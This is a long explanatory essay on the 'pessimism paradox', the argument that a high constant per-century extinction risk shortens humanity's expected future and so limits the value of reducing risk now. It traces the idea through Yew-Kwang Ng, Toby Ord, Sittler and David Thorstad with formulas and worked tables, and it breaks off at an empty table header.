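# The pessimism paradox in the value of reducing existential risk

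## Why a high risk every century means a short expected future

The pessimism paradox is that, on some assumptions, the people who rate the risk of human extinction highest have the least reason to think that reducing it is enormously valuable. If the risk is high in every century, humanity probably has few centuries left, so an action that gets it safely through the present one gains only a short future. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng showed in 2016 that a higher probability of extinction can either raise or lower the amount worth paying to reduce that probability. The philosopher David Thorstad used the same kind of arithmetic in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue against philosophers who rank preventing extinction far above causes such as global poverty.

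### The terms

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Besides extinction, Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a permanent totalitarian world regime would count as an existential catastrophe even though people would still be alive. Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so that nothing of value happens afterwards. In a note to *High risk, low reward*, he doubts that a more detailed treatment would make reducing the risk any more important, though he does not work one out.

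*Per-century risk*, written r, is the probability that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century, if humanity has survived until then. Any one action affects only part of this risk. *Background risk* is this century's risk from other causes plus the risk in all later centuries. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years at about one in 30, and the risk from all causes at one in six. A programme that removes a hundredth of the pandemic risk therefore removes about a five-hundredth of the total risk, and it may do nothing to reduce risk in the following century.

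A *relative reduction* is measured as a fraction of the original risk, and an *absolute reduction* is measured in percentage points. Cutting a risk from 20% to 18% is a relative reduction of 10% and an absolute reduction of two points. The same relative reduction of a 2% risk removes only 0.2 points.

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives. A very small probability can therefore matter a great deal if the stakes are large enough.

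### From a vast future to astronomical value

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, so the second war would prevent nearly all of human history.

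Bostrom put numbers on this. If Earth can support a billion people at any one time for a billion years, and a normal life lasts about a century, there is room for 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) more lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in a hundred million, would then save an expected hundred million lives. Bostrom's figure rises from this cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives to at least 10⁵² if future minds run on computers and spread through space, and almost any reduction in the risk then outweighs almost any ordinary good deed.

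The sum depends on the moral premises that lives usually have positive value, that the values of separate lives add up, and that a life counts the same whether it is lived now or in a million years. Many philosophers reject at least one of these premises, but Thorstad grants them because he wants an argument that could persuade someone who accepts them all. He calls the sum's conclusion the *astronomical value thesis*: the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high expected value.

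The thesis does not require the risk to be high, but many of its defenders believe that it is. Thorstad calls this belief *existential risk pessimism*. He sets the risk at 20% per century for illustration and cites three estimates as typical, though they do not measure the same thing.

The oldest estimate comes from Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he gave present civilisation odds "no better than 50-50" of lasting to the end of the century. Tickell (2003) quotes and doubts this claim in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees said he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought the death of everyone unlikely. Such a setback is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, so his 50% is a poor guide to r, and Rees would presumably put r a good deal lower.

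The second figure, which does concern extinction, comes from an informal survey of participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Their median best guess for the probability of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected several biases to have affected the rest. Bostrom later added that the respondents did not necessarily represent the wider community of experts.

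Ord's 2020 figure of one in six is his best guess at the chance that humanity will not get through the next hundred years with its potential intact, so it includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. It also counts a catastrophe from the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies of it. The figure already allows for the efforts Ord expects people to make. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be about one in three if humanity went on mostly ignoring the risks. He offers the numbers in the book only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes in full. People who cite the figure tend to leave out these qualifications. For example, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, gives one in six as the odds of the complete loss of the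 species. In *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after the book, Ord judged the existential risk from climate change to be lower than before and the risk from nuclear weapons to be higher.

All three figures cover the risk only until about the end of this century. Applying one of them to every century adds an assumption that is not part of the estimate, and the paradox depends on that assumption.

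### How constant risk compounds

Suppose the risk, r, is the same in every century. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r. To survive two, humanity has to get through the first and then the second, so the chance is (1 − r)², and the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 20%, the chance of survival is 80% after one century, 64% after two, 41% after four and about 11% after ten. The chance of lasting a hundred centuries, roughly the time since farming began, is about one in five billion.

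Ord applies the same arithmetic to the past. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, our chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore have been well below 1%, and Ord's pessimism comes almost entirely from human-made dangers.

The expected number of further centuries comes from adding up these chances. The next century contributes one century times the probability of surviving it, the one after contributes one times the probability of surviving both, and so on:

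(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ..., which equals exactly four. A few unusually long futures raise that average, and humanity has about a 59% chance of not lasting four centuries. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the expected number is 999.

Yearly and per-century rates are easy to confuse. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. As Bostrom notes, that compounds to 9.5% over a century. At that rate the expected future is nine or ten centuries, while at 0.1% per century it is about a hundred times as long.

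Let v be the value of one century at the present level. These models count a century's value only if humanity survives to the end of it, so a century with a catastrophe in its last year counts for nothing. This is crude, but counting the final century in full would add only one v to the total.

Now let S, the *value of survival*, be the expected value of this century and all later ones, given that humanity survives this century. This century's v is then certain. The next century's counts with probability 1 − r, the one after with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

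S = v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

A shorter derivation gives the same answer. Let S be the expected value of the future, including this century, if humanity survives this century. Survival secures v and leaves a 1 − r chance of surviving the next century, which would put humanity in the same position again. So S = v + (1 − r)S, which gives S = v/r. Because humanity still has to get through this century, the whole future is worth (1 − r)S today, or v(1 − r)/r. At r = 20%, that is 4v.

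| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | Expected further centuries | Value of survival, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | 4 | 5v |
| One in six | 16% | 1 in 80 million | 5 | 6v |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 99 | 100v |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 999 | 1,000v |

Even the expected future in the bottom row is far shorter than Parfit's billion years, or ten million centuries. An expected future that long would require a risk of about one in ten million per century.

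### The paradox

Most people think that a large danger deserves more effort than a small one, and they are right if humanity faces the danger only once. Halving a one-off risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of having a future, while halving a one-off risk of 2% adds only one. The future that follows is the same in both cases, so the first action is worth ten times as much. Thorstad, in a blog post also titled *High Risk, Low Reward*, describes how this intuition has shaped the debate: people who want more work on existential risk try to show that the situation is dire, and their opponents try to show that it is not so bad.

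If the risk r recurs every century, a higher r makes this century more dangerous and also shrinks the future that survival would secure, because S = v/r. Bostrom's cautious estimate shows how large this effect is. A billion people living hundred-year lives make a billion lives per century, so at a risk of 20% per century, S is five billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by the same millionth of a percentage point then gives an expected gain of 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the expected gain is 10,000 lives.

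Bostrom's arithmetic is correct for a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe strikes at any time in the billion years. An action that makes only this century safer does not achieve that cut, since humanity still has to get through the other ten million centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists using cumulative risk instead of the risk in a single period as a common error in such calculations, and neglecting background risk as another.

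A higher constant risk makes any given relative reduction larger in percentage points, but it also shortens the future that the reduction protects. Riley Harris explains in a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper that halving a high risk this century improves our chances of reaching a future that is likely to be short, while halving a low risk removes very little risk. In the simplest model, the two effects cancel exactly for a relative reduction, but a higher risk lowers the value of an absolute reduction.

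This is surprising, but it is not a contradiction. Nor does it make preventing extinction unimportant, because v is the value of a whole century of human life, including the lives of everyone now alive, and *High risk, low reward* leaves room for efforts cheap enough to be worth making for the sake of present people alone. Pessimism and the astronomical value thesis can also both be true. If this century's risk is r₁ and the risk in each later century is r₂, the value of surviving this century is v/r₂, which does not depend on r₁. A person who thinks r₁ is very high and r₂ is very low can therefore consistently hold that getting through this century is worth an astronomical amount. Thorstad calls that combination, high risk for a limited period and very low risk afterwards, the *time of perils* hypothesis. Ord believes something close to it, partly because risk compounds. He told Wiblin and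 colleagues that humanity would not survive many centuries at a risk of one in six, so the present danger can last only a handful of centuries before humanity either reduces the risk or succumbs to it.

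## Yew-Kwang Ng on extinction risk as a discount rate and as a target, 1991 to 2018

Economists came to link extinction risk to the value of the future through discounting. A *discount rate* is the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year people wait for it. Many economists think it unfair to give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later, but they accept one reason for discounting it, which is that humanity may be extinct by then. The Stern Review discounted future welfare for this reason, assuming an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, so welfare a century from now counts for about 90% as much as the same welfare today.

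Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Review's figure of 0.1% was far too high, while many of the Review's critics thought it was too low. In *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, a paper on climate policy printed in 2011, Ng (2010) called the figure "VERY excessive" as an estimate of extinction risk and said it should be at least ten times lower. The effect of this difference looks small over one century but grows enormous over a hundred centuries.

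| Chance of extinction per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Life expectancy of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero | 100 years |
| 0.1% (Stern Review) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% (Ng's upper limit) | 99% | 90% | 37% | 10,000 years |

Ng's evidence comes from natural history. Vertebrate species last two to four million years on average, and widespread species that can live almost anywhere, like ours, usually last longer than those tied to one habitat. A lifespan of two million years corresponds to a risk of 0.00005% a year, so even Ng's 0.01% is 200 times the natural rate. That leaves much room for man-made dangers, but we cannot judge from fossils whether it is enough, since no earlier species had nuclear weapons. Ng grants that modern technology may have raised the risk, but he argues that humanity will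 very probably cope with global warming, if imperfectly, unless it insists on business as usual. His low rate therefore depends partly on a forecast about policy.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later critique of Thorstad, notes that a person who finds Stern and Ng equally credible will end up much closer to Ng's estimate of annual risk, rather than halfway between the two. The average of a 1,000-year and a 10,000-year life expectancy is 5,500 years, which matches a constant risk of about 0.018% a year.

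### Why consumption and welfare have different discount rates

A rate of 0.01% seems to clash with ordinary economic practice, in which rates of about 5% are common. At 5%, an income of $10,000 a year that starts 201 years from now and lasts for ever is worth $11.56 today. Ng accepts rates like this for consumption, meaning the goods and services that people buy. His explanation uses a formula from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

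ρ = δ + ηg

Here ρ is the yearly discount rate on consumption and δ is the rate on welfare. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 2, a 1% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar about 2% less valuable. With growth of 2% a year, ηg is then 4%, before any allowance for extinction. William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, who both reviewed the Stern Review, arrived at 5.5% and 6% for ρ. Ng thinks η is probably high, because happiness surveys suggest that beyond a moderate income, more consumption adds little to the happiness of a whole society.

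So a dollar in the year 2300 deserves little weight, mainly because its owner will probably be rich. But being rich doesn't make the owner's welfare matter less, so the discount rate for welfare omits ηg and keeps only δ. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng put the annual discount rate at about 5% for dollars and 0.01% or less for welfare. After 200 years at these rates, a dollar keeps about 0.006% of its weight and a unit of welfare keeps at least 98%.

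A 5% discount rate makes the benefit of cutting emissions almost vanish if the only effect is to make our descendants somewhat richer. But if cutting emissions also lowers the chance of extinction, people in rich countries are giving up some spending that adds little to their happiness to protect the whole value of future lives. Ng points out that people in most countries, including many poor ones, rate their happiness at seven or more out of ten, so he takes the value of a life to be large compared with the value of some extra spending.

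### Very cautious or extremely cautious

Ng (1991) had started from a more abstract problem in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, which asked how to judge projects such as nuclear power or genetic engineering that bring gains but may slightly lower humanity's chance of survival. An extremely cautious society rejects every such project, while a very cautious one accepts a small risk if the gain is large enough. Ng argued that the choice depends on whether the expected welfare of the future is finite or infinite.

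Suppose that people today give future welfare only a thousandth of the weight they give their own. If future welfare is infinite, a thousandth of it is infinite too, and so is the expected loss from a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it. People with only a slight concern for the future would therefore have to refuse every risk to survival, just as perfectly impartial people would.

An infinite total is less far-fetched than it sounds. If total welfare is W today and grows at a rate i, while the yearly chance of extinction is δ, then expected welfare over all time is

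W/(δ − i)

so long as δ is greater than i. If welfare grows at least as fast as the chance of survival shrinks, the sum has no limit. When Ng wrote, world population alone was growing by more than 1% a year, well above any extinction rate he found plausible.

Ng answered that such growth cannot last. A population that grows by 1% a year for 20,000 years would need more mass for human bodies alone than exists within 20,000 light-years. Doubling the time lets settlers travelling at the speed of light reach only eight times as much matter, but it squares the factor by which the population has grown. Happiness per person is also limited, because a brain of a given size can feel only so much. Genetic engineering might raise this limit a millionfold, but not indefinitely. He concluded that expected welfare is finite and that humanity should be very cautious, but not extremely cautious. Ng later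 used the same argument against a theorem of Weitzman's that seemed to require people to give up all present consumption to avert a catastrophe.

In the 1991 paper, Ng also considered how the risk might change over time. Humanity might be especially vulnerable for the next thousand years or so and fairly safe afterwards, an early version of the time of perils hypothesis. Or it might be fairly safe until the sun burns out. Ng saw no strong enough reason for either view, because nuclear war threatens us now but something much more destructive may threaten people a thousand years from now. He settled on a constant rate because so little is known and because it makes the mathematics much easier. The pessimism paradox relies on the same assumption, and Ng's defence of it is fairly modest.

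### Extinction risk as something policy can change

In 1991 Ng treated δ mostly as a fact about the world to which people adjust, but in the climate paper it depends partly on what people do. The change matters because the two kinds of risk have opposite implications for how much we should sacrifice for the future. A higher risk from something beyond our control, such as a collision with a large asteroid, makes all future benefits less certain and so weakens the case for sacrificing anything for them. Economists call such a risk *exogenous*, meaning that it comes from outside the system they are studying. But Ng thought that a higher risk from global warming strengthened the case for sacrifice, because the sacrifice would reduce the risk.

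Ng illustrated the two roles of extinction risk with a house in a region prone to bushfires. The more likely the house is to burn down, the less sense it makes to redecorate the living room, since the work may soon be lost. But the owner has more reason to clear the brush around the house or rebuild with less flammable materials. Economists who treat δ as fixed in effect consider only how the risk lowers the value of other investments, and leave out the value of reducing the risk itself.

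A reviewer of the paper had objected that standard discounting gives a strange result for low-lying island states. Because rising seas threaten their existence, it implies that they should discount the future heavily and do less to mitigate climate change. Ng replied that the reviewer's intuition was right and the analysis was wrong, because it left out the effect of mitigation on δ. This reply works better for the world as a whole than for a small island state, which hardly changes the global risk by cutting its own emissions and so faces a nearly exogenous danger.

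Tsur and Zemel had already taken account of the way policy changes δ, though Ng wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had. In *Endogenous discounting and climate policy* (2008), they added the yearly chance of an abrupt climate catastrophe to the discount rate and found that the rate rises and depends on climate policy. In their model, the best policy ends greenhouse gas emissions at a definite date, so the risk from emissions eventually disappears. They also found that a competitive economy does not reflect the rate's dependence on policy. Every polluter adds to a danger that everyone shares, much as in the case of the island.

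Ng compared three policies in a simple simulation to show how much the effect matters. Under all three, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.01% in the first century.

| Policy | Consumption growth per year, first and second century | Extinction risk per year, second century and later | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2%, then 1% | 0.03%, then 0.04% | 3,412 |
| Emission cuts that do not affect extinction risk | 1.5%, then 1.52% | 0.03%, then 0.04% | 3,396 |
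| Stronger cuts that lower extinction risk | 1.4%, then 1.6% | 0.02%, then 0.03% | 5,014 |

Emission cuts slightly lower expected welfare if they change only the timing of consumption, but raise it by almost half if they also reduce the yearly extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. Ng chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, not as estimates.

Nearly all of the gain comes after year 200, because the lower risk in the third policy is permanent. If the reduction ended in year 200, it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the second century by about one percentage point, which is worth roughly 31 in Ng's units, compared with about 1,600 for the permanent reduction. The policy reduces welfare by about 22 units in the first two centuries, so the temporary version would barely be worthwhile. The simulation therefore supports measures that reduce the risk permanently much more strongly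 than measures that get humanity through a single dangerous century.

### Two opposing effects

In the climate paper, Ng stated without qualification that a higher risk from global warming should make people more willing to act against it. By 2016 he had changed his mind. In the abstract of *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, he reported that, "unexpectedly", a higher probability of extinction may either increase or decrease our willingness to reduce it, and that the paper gives precise conditions for each. In the same paper, he also returned to the burning house and examined the intuition behind it.

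Ng gave the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford in February 2018. In the published text, *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng 2018), he repeated that a higher human-made risk may make us more willing to sacrifice present benefits, because there is more risk to remove. A footnote to the fire example adds that the future benefits also become less certain, so the two effects work in opposite directions and "the net outcome may go either way".

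In the house example, clearing the brush is worth the trouble because the owner expects to go on living there. If fires are so frequent that the house will almost certainly burn within a few years anyway, saving it this summer gains only those few years. The fire risk that makes clearing useful also shortens the time the house is likely to stand. This is hard to see in Ng's original example, partly because a cleared strip of land may protect the house for many summers and partly because homeowners rarely think of fire as recurring every year.

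The same thing happens in the formula behind Ng's simulation. Welfare in the far future is worth about 1/(δ − i), where δ is the yearly extinction risk and i, the growth of welfare, is 0.01% a year. Permanently cutting the risk from 0.04% to 0.03% raises this value from about 3,330 to 5,000, a gain of nearly 1,700. If the risk is ten times as high, the same proportional cut, from 0.4% to 0.3%, raises the value only from about 256 to 345, a gain of less than 90. The second cut is ten times as large in percentage points, but the gain is about a nineteenth as large.

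Health economists have described a similar ambiguity in how much individuals will pay to reduce their own risk of death. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* describes two effects. Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt found that people will pay less to reduce one risk when a second risk rises. This is the "why bother" effect, and it is why a patient with a fatal heart condition gains less from cancer screening. The "dead anyway" effect, which the study credits to John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser, makes people willing to pay more, because those who will probably die soon have less use for their savings. When a person faces both risks at once, the net result is ambiguous. The "why bother" effect applies well to humanity as a whole. The "dead anyway" effect is less similar to Ng's argument, in which people will pay more because a bigger danger leaves more risk to remove.

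### An illustration with two sources of risk

A small model, which is an illustration and not Ng's own, can separate the two effects. Its results should not be read as his 2016 conditions.

Suppose that two independent dangers threaten humanity in every century. One causes extinction with probability b, and nobody can do anything about it. The other causes extinction with probability c, and people can reduce it. Humanity survives a century only if it escapes both, which has probability (1 − b)(1 − c). The total risk per century is therefore

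r = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c) = b + c − bc

Now let people cut the second danger by a fraction f, in this century only. Its probability falls from c to c − fc. The chance of surviving the century rises by fc(1 − b), where the factor 1 − b appears because escaping the second danger is no help if the first one strikes. Surviving the century is worth v/r, as before. Multiplying the gain in probability by this value gives

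value of the cut = f·v·c(1 − b)/(b + c − bc)

If b is zero, c has no effect and the formula reduces to f·v, the result Thorstad states for a single danger on the Practical Ethics blog. If b is above zero, the value rises as c increases and falls as b increases. The table gives the value as a multiple of f·v.

| | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| b = 10% | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
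| b = 50% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

If the reducible danger is 10% per century and the other danger is 1%, halving the first for one century is worth 0.91 × ½, or about 0.45, of a century at the present level. It is worth about half as much if the other danger is 10%, and a tenth as much if it is 50%. People who become more pessimistic about dangers they cannot change should therefore value the work less. If they become more pessimistic about the danger they are working on, they should value it more, but the value never exceeds f·v, a fraction of one century's value, however large c becomes.

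The second result holds only for relative reductions. An absolute reduction, a, is worth a·v(1 − b)/(b + c − bc), which falls when either danger grows. With b at 10%, removing one percentage point is worth about 8% of a century if c is 1%, and less than 2% of a century if c is 50%. So whether a bigger danger makes the work more valuable depends on whether it is also easier to reduce. For example, a government that finds twice as many leaking pipelines can perhaps close twice as many, but a team that can guard one laboratory can still guard only one when there are fifty.

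A risk belongs in c if the action under consideration changes it and in b if it doesn't, so the line between b and c also doesn't quite match Ng's line between natural and human-made risk. An asteroid is a natural risk, but it belongs in c for a space agency that can deflect it. A charity may have no influence over a weapons programme in a hostile country abroad, even though that risk is human-made. Ng's division is still a good rough guide, because he thinks the natural dangers are rare and can mostly wait for better technology, while people today can do more about the human-made ones.

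### Why Ng still put extinction first

In the lecture, Ng was still "quite confident" that preventing extinction should be the world's top priority, ahead of reducing animal suffering, which he ranked second. Extinction would eliminate many centuries of future welfare, and he expected those centuries to be far better than ours, since brain stimulation and genetic engineering might raise human happiness enormously. Under a wide range of assumptions, he estimated that the benefits of reducing extinction risk would be many thousands of times the costs. Among human-made dangers, he concentrated on climate change, and he thought the threat from superintelligent AI could largely wait.

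Ng's confidence depends on δ being very low. He considers one argument that it is actually high. The galaxy has billions of stars, yet nobody has visited us, which might mean that civilisations usually destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage. He replies that the galaxy is 100,000 light-years across, so most civilisations could not have reached us yet even if they had survived. He adds that δ can stay low if humanity behaves responsibly over the next century or two, particularly once people live on other planets. This is close to the time of perils view, which he had found too weakly supported in 1991.

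Ng ended with a choice between two growth rates. If income per person grows by 1.5% a year, people 300 years from now will be 87 times as rich as we are. If environmental protection lowers growth to 1.4%, they will be only about 65 times as rich, but they would hardly notice the loss and are more likely to be born. The argument is persuasive if the extinction risk is Ng's 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, more than twenty times Ng's figure. If that risk continued for ever, surviving this century would be worth 5v instead of about 100v.

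## The constant-risk model, from Ord and Adamczewski to Thorstad, 2014 to 2023

Ng's simulation made extinction less likely in every century after the first. It did not show the value of making one century safer if the danger then returns, or how that value depends on the size of the danger. Toby Ord had already built a model that covers both. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he found that the value is "large, but not overwhelming" on a simple and natural model, and asked what further assumptions would make it vast. Thorstad still cited Ord's report as an unpublished manuscript in 2022.

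*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018, cited by Thorstad under the name Thomas Adamczewski) starts from a private paper of Ord's and puts its argument in a more general framework. The value of a future century is the chance that humanity reaches it, times the number of beings alive then, times the average value of their lives. The pessimism paradox mainly concerns the chance of reaching that century. In analyzing this chance, Sittler separated this century's risk from the risk in later centuries and compared two ways of measuring a reduction in risk.

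Ord then included the argument in an appendix to *The Precipice*. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had started with the most obvious model because sceptics might distrust one with many special features, such as a low risk in later centuries. He was mainly answering people who dismiss existential risk because it is small. He replied that if the risk is small, humanity can expect a long future, which makes survival more valuable. He added that his allies may also be mistaken when they argue that reducing existential risk matters because the risk is high.

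Thorstad made that last remark the main argument. The 2022 working paper credits the "Ord-Adamczewski model", and its central formula was already in Sittler's manuscript. Thorstad added proofs, a version in which the value of a century grows with the square of time, and a long argument against expecting risk to fall soon. In the 2023 article, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad named the astronomical value thesis, considered value that grows even faster, and drew out the consequences for moral philosophy.

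### What a safer century is worth

What Thorstad calls the Simple Model has three assumptions:

1. Every century has the same value, v, if humanity survives it.
2. The risk, r, is the same in every century.
3. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr. The value of survival, S, is v/r in both cases, because it depends only on v and the later risks. The expected value of the future is therefore

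- without the action: (1 − r) × v/r
- with the action: (1 − r + fr) × v/r

The difference is fr × v/r, which equals f·v. The risk has dropped out, so a given relative reduction has the same value whether the risk is large or small. Here are the steps for a 10% relative reduction:

| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| This century's risk after the cut | 18% | 1.8% |
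| Value of survival, S | 5v | 50v |
| Expected value of the future before the cut | 4v | 49v |
| Expected value of the future after the cut | 4.1v | 49.1v |
| Gain | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Since f cannot be more than 1, no action of this kind is worth more than v, the value of a single century. A shield that protected humanity perfectly for a hundred years and then failed would give people one certain century, after which they would face the same prospects they face today. The shield would be worth v because it would add one century to the front of an otherwise unchanged future.

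*High risk, low reward* illustrates the limit with an action that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth. In a world of eight billion people, a century contains 800 billion years of life, so a trillionth is about ten months of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good. But this result depends heavily on the tiny fraction. Cutting the risk by a thousandth would be worth 800 million years of life, and a programme that achieved it for $10 billion would be paying $12.50 per year of life. The limit rules out astronomical value but still allows excellent value, depending on how much actual programmes reduce the risk.

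Sittler reports that Ord found the limit reasonable. Under the model, halving this century's risk adds half a century of civilisation, and Ord thought this gain was in keeping with the difficulty of the task. To halve the risk, people might have to give up new technologies or live with much stronger surveillance.

### Percentage points

An absolute reduction, a, is worth a × S, or a·v/r, because each percentage point removed is worth the same share of S. Thorstad writes this as f·v/r, where f now means the points removed. The same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%, a hundred times as much.

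The hundredfold difference follows directly from the first result. Taking 0.1 percentage points off a risk of 0.2% halves it, while taking the same amount off a risk of 20% removes only one part in 200. The ratio a/r is the relative reduction f, so a·v/r equals f·v. The limit of one century still applies, because a cannot exceed r.

The two measures are easy to confuse. Sittler writes at one point that if later risk is 1% per century, halving this century's risk would add fifty centuries to humanity's expected future. That is correct if "halving" means removing fifty percentage points, which requires this century's risk to be at least 50%. If this century's risk is also 1%, halving it adds half a century, as Sittler finds a page later.

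### What the same effort achieves

Neither formula shows how a government or a charity should spend its money, because people choose how much effort to make, and the reduction in risk results from that effort. Under constant risk and constant value, the case for spending depends on what share of the risk a given effort removes, and whether that share is larger when the risk is high.

Thorstad considers a pessimist who objects that cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so a fair comparison would use equal reductions in percentage points. Thorstad correctly replies that this makes matters worse for the pessimist, whose argument requires large risks to be easier to halve. If they are harder to halve, the same effort removes a smaller share of them and achieves less.

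Ord and Sittler think equal percentage points are the wrong comparison for a different reason. When few points of risk remain, each one is probably harder to remove, because people will already have taken the easy precautions. They therefore treat removing equal fractions of the risk as about equally difficult. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that this was a guess, and that it fails if catastrophe is almost certain. A risk of 99.999% suggests that many separate things are going wrong, so fixing one of them would hardly help.

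For readers who know some mathematics, Ord suggested measuring progress in *log odds*. The odds of a catastrophe are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% has odds of one to four. On the log-odds scale, equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors. Suppose, then, that a certain effort always takes 1% off the odds. A little algebra shows that it takes about (1 − r) × 1% off the risk, so its value is about (1 − r) × 1% of a century:

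| Risk per century | Relative reduction in the risk | Value of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.998% | 0.00998v |
| 20% | 0.8% | 0.008v |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.005v |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.0001v |

Under this assumption, pessimism also lowers the value of the work, but only slightly until the risk becomes extreme. Raising the risk from 0.2% to Thorstad's illustrative 20% reduces the value by about a fifth. The reduction would be 99% if the same effort always removed the same number of percentage points.

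In the same interview, Arden Koehler offered an argument in the pessimists' favor. A very high risk might mean that humanity is doing something really stupid, in which case there could be an easy way to cut the risk in half. If a budget that cuts a 2% risk to 1.9% could cut a 20% risk to 16%, it would be worth 0.05v in the safer world and 0.2v in the more dangerous one. Pessimism would then make the work four times as valuable, even with constant risk. However, the model assumes that humanity does the same stupid thing again next century. If people stopped for good, the reduction would last and the formula would no longer apply.

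*Existential risk*, a reply to Ord's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that how much an extra contribution achieves also depends on what else people are putting into the work. More researchers may achieve little if what the work lacks is political support, and a field may need to pass some threshold before extra money does any good. A neglected problem is therefore not always easy to make progress on.

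The post includes an example in which labour and capital together reduce the yearly risk along a bell curve. Doubling the labour when the risk is about 30% a year raises the expected value of the future from 3.24 to 4.17 years' worth. Doubling the capital when people are already doing forty times as much work on the problem raises it from 1,268 to 255,754. Most of the gap between these gains comes from making the reduction permanent. If it lasted only a year, the two doublings would be worth 0.22 and 0.995 of a year, because they remove 22% and 99.5% of the risk. The rest comes from the bell curve, whose tail is so thin that a little more effort removes almost all of a small risk. Real risks may not follow such a curve, and it is at least as natural to assume that the last bit of risk is the hardest to remove.

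None of these rules is based on data about existential risks, and it is hard to see how one could be. Equal fractions is a reasonable default, and under that rule the value of the work does not depend on the level of a constant risk. The stronger claim, that pessimism makes the work a hundred times less valuable, holds only if the same effort removes the same number of percentage points at every level of risk. Ord and Sittler find that assumption the least plausible.

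### This century's risk and later risk

The letter r does two jobs in the derivation. It is the danger that the action reduces, and it is also the danger that will cut short the future afterwards. To separate them, take r₁ again as this century's risk and r₂ as the later risk. The action removes f·r₁ of risk, and each unit of risk removed is worth S, so

value of the action = f·r₁·S

Greater pessimism about every century raises r₁ and lowers S. In the interview, Ord compares a constant risk of 50% with one of 1%. At 50%, there is fifty times as much risk to remove, but the future is a fiftieth as long, two centuries instead of a hundred. The two changes cancel exactly because S is v/r, which halves whenever the risk doubles. If S fell faster, as it does when later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, pessimism would lower the value of reducing risk.

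Since S depends only on the later risk, it equals v/r₂. The formula becomes

value of the action = f·v·r₁/r₂

Thorstad's result is the case where r₁ = r₂, so the ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to f·v. Sittler had in effect first derived the more general formula, in which each unit of risk removed this century adds 1/r₂ centuries, and then set the two risks equal. The table gives the value of a 10% relative reduction in risk this century.

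| | Later risk of 20% | Later risk of 2% | Later risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
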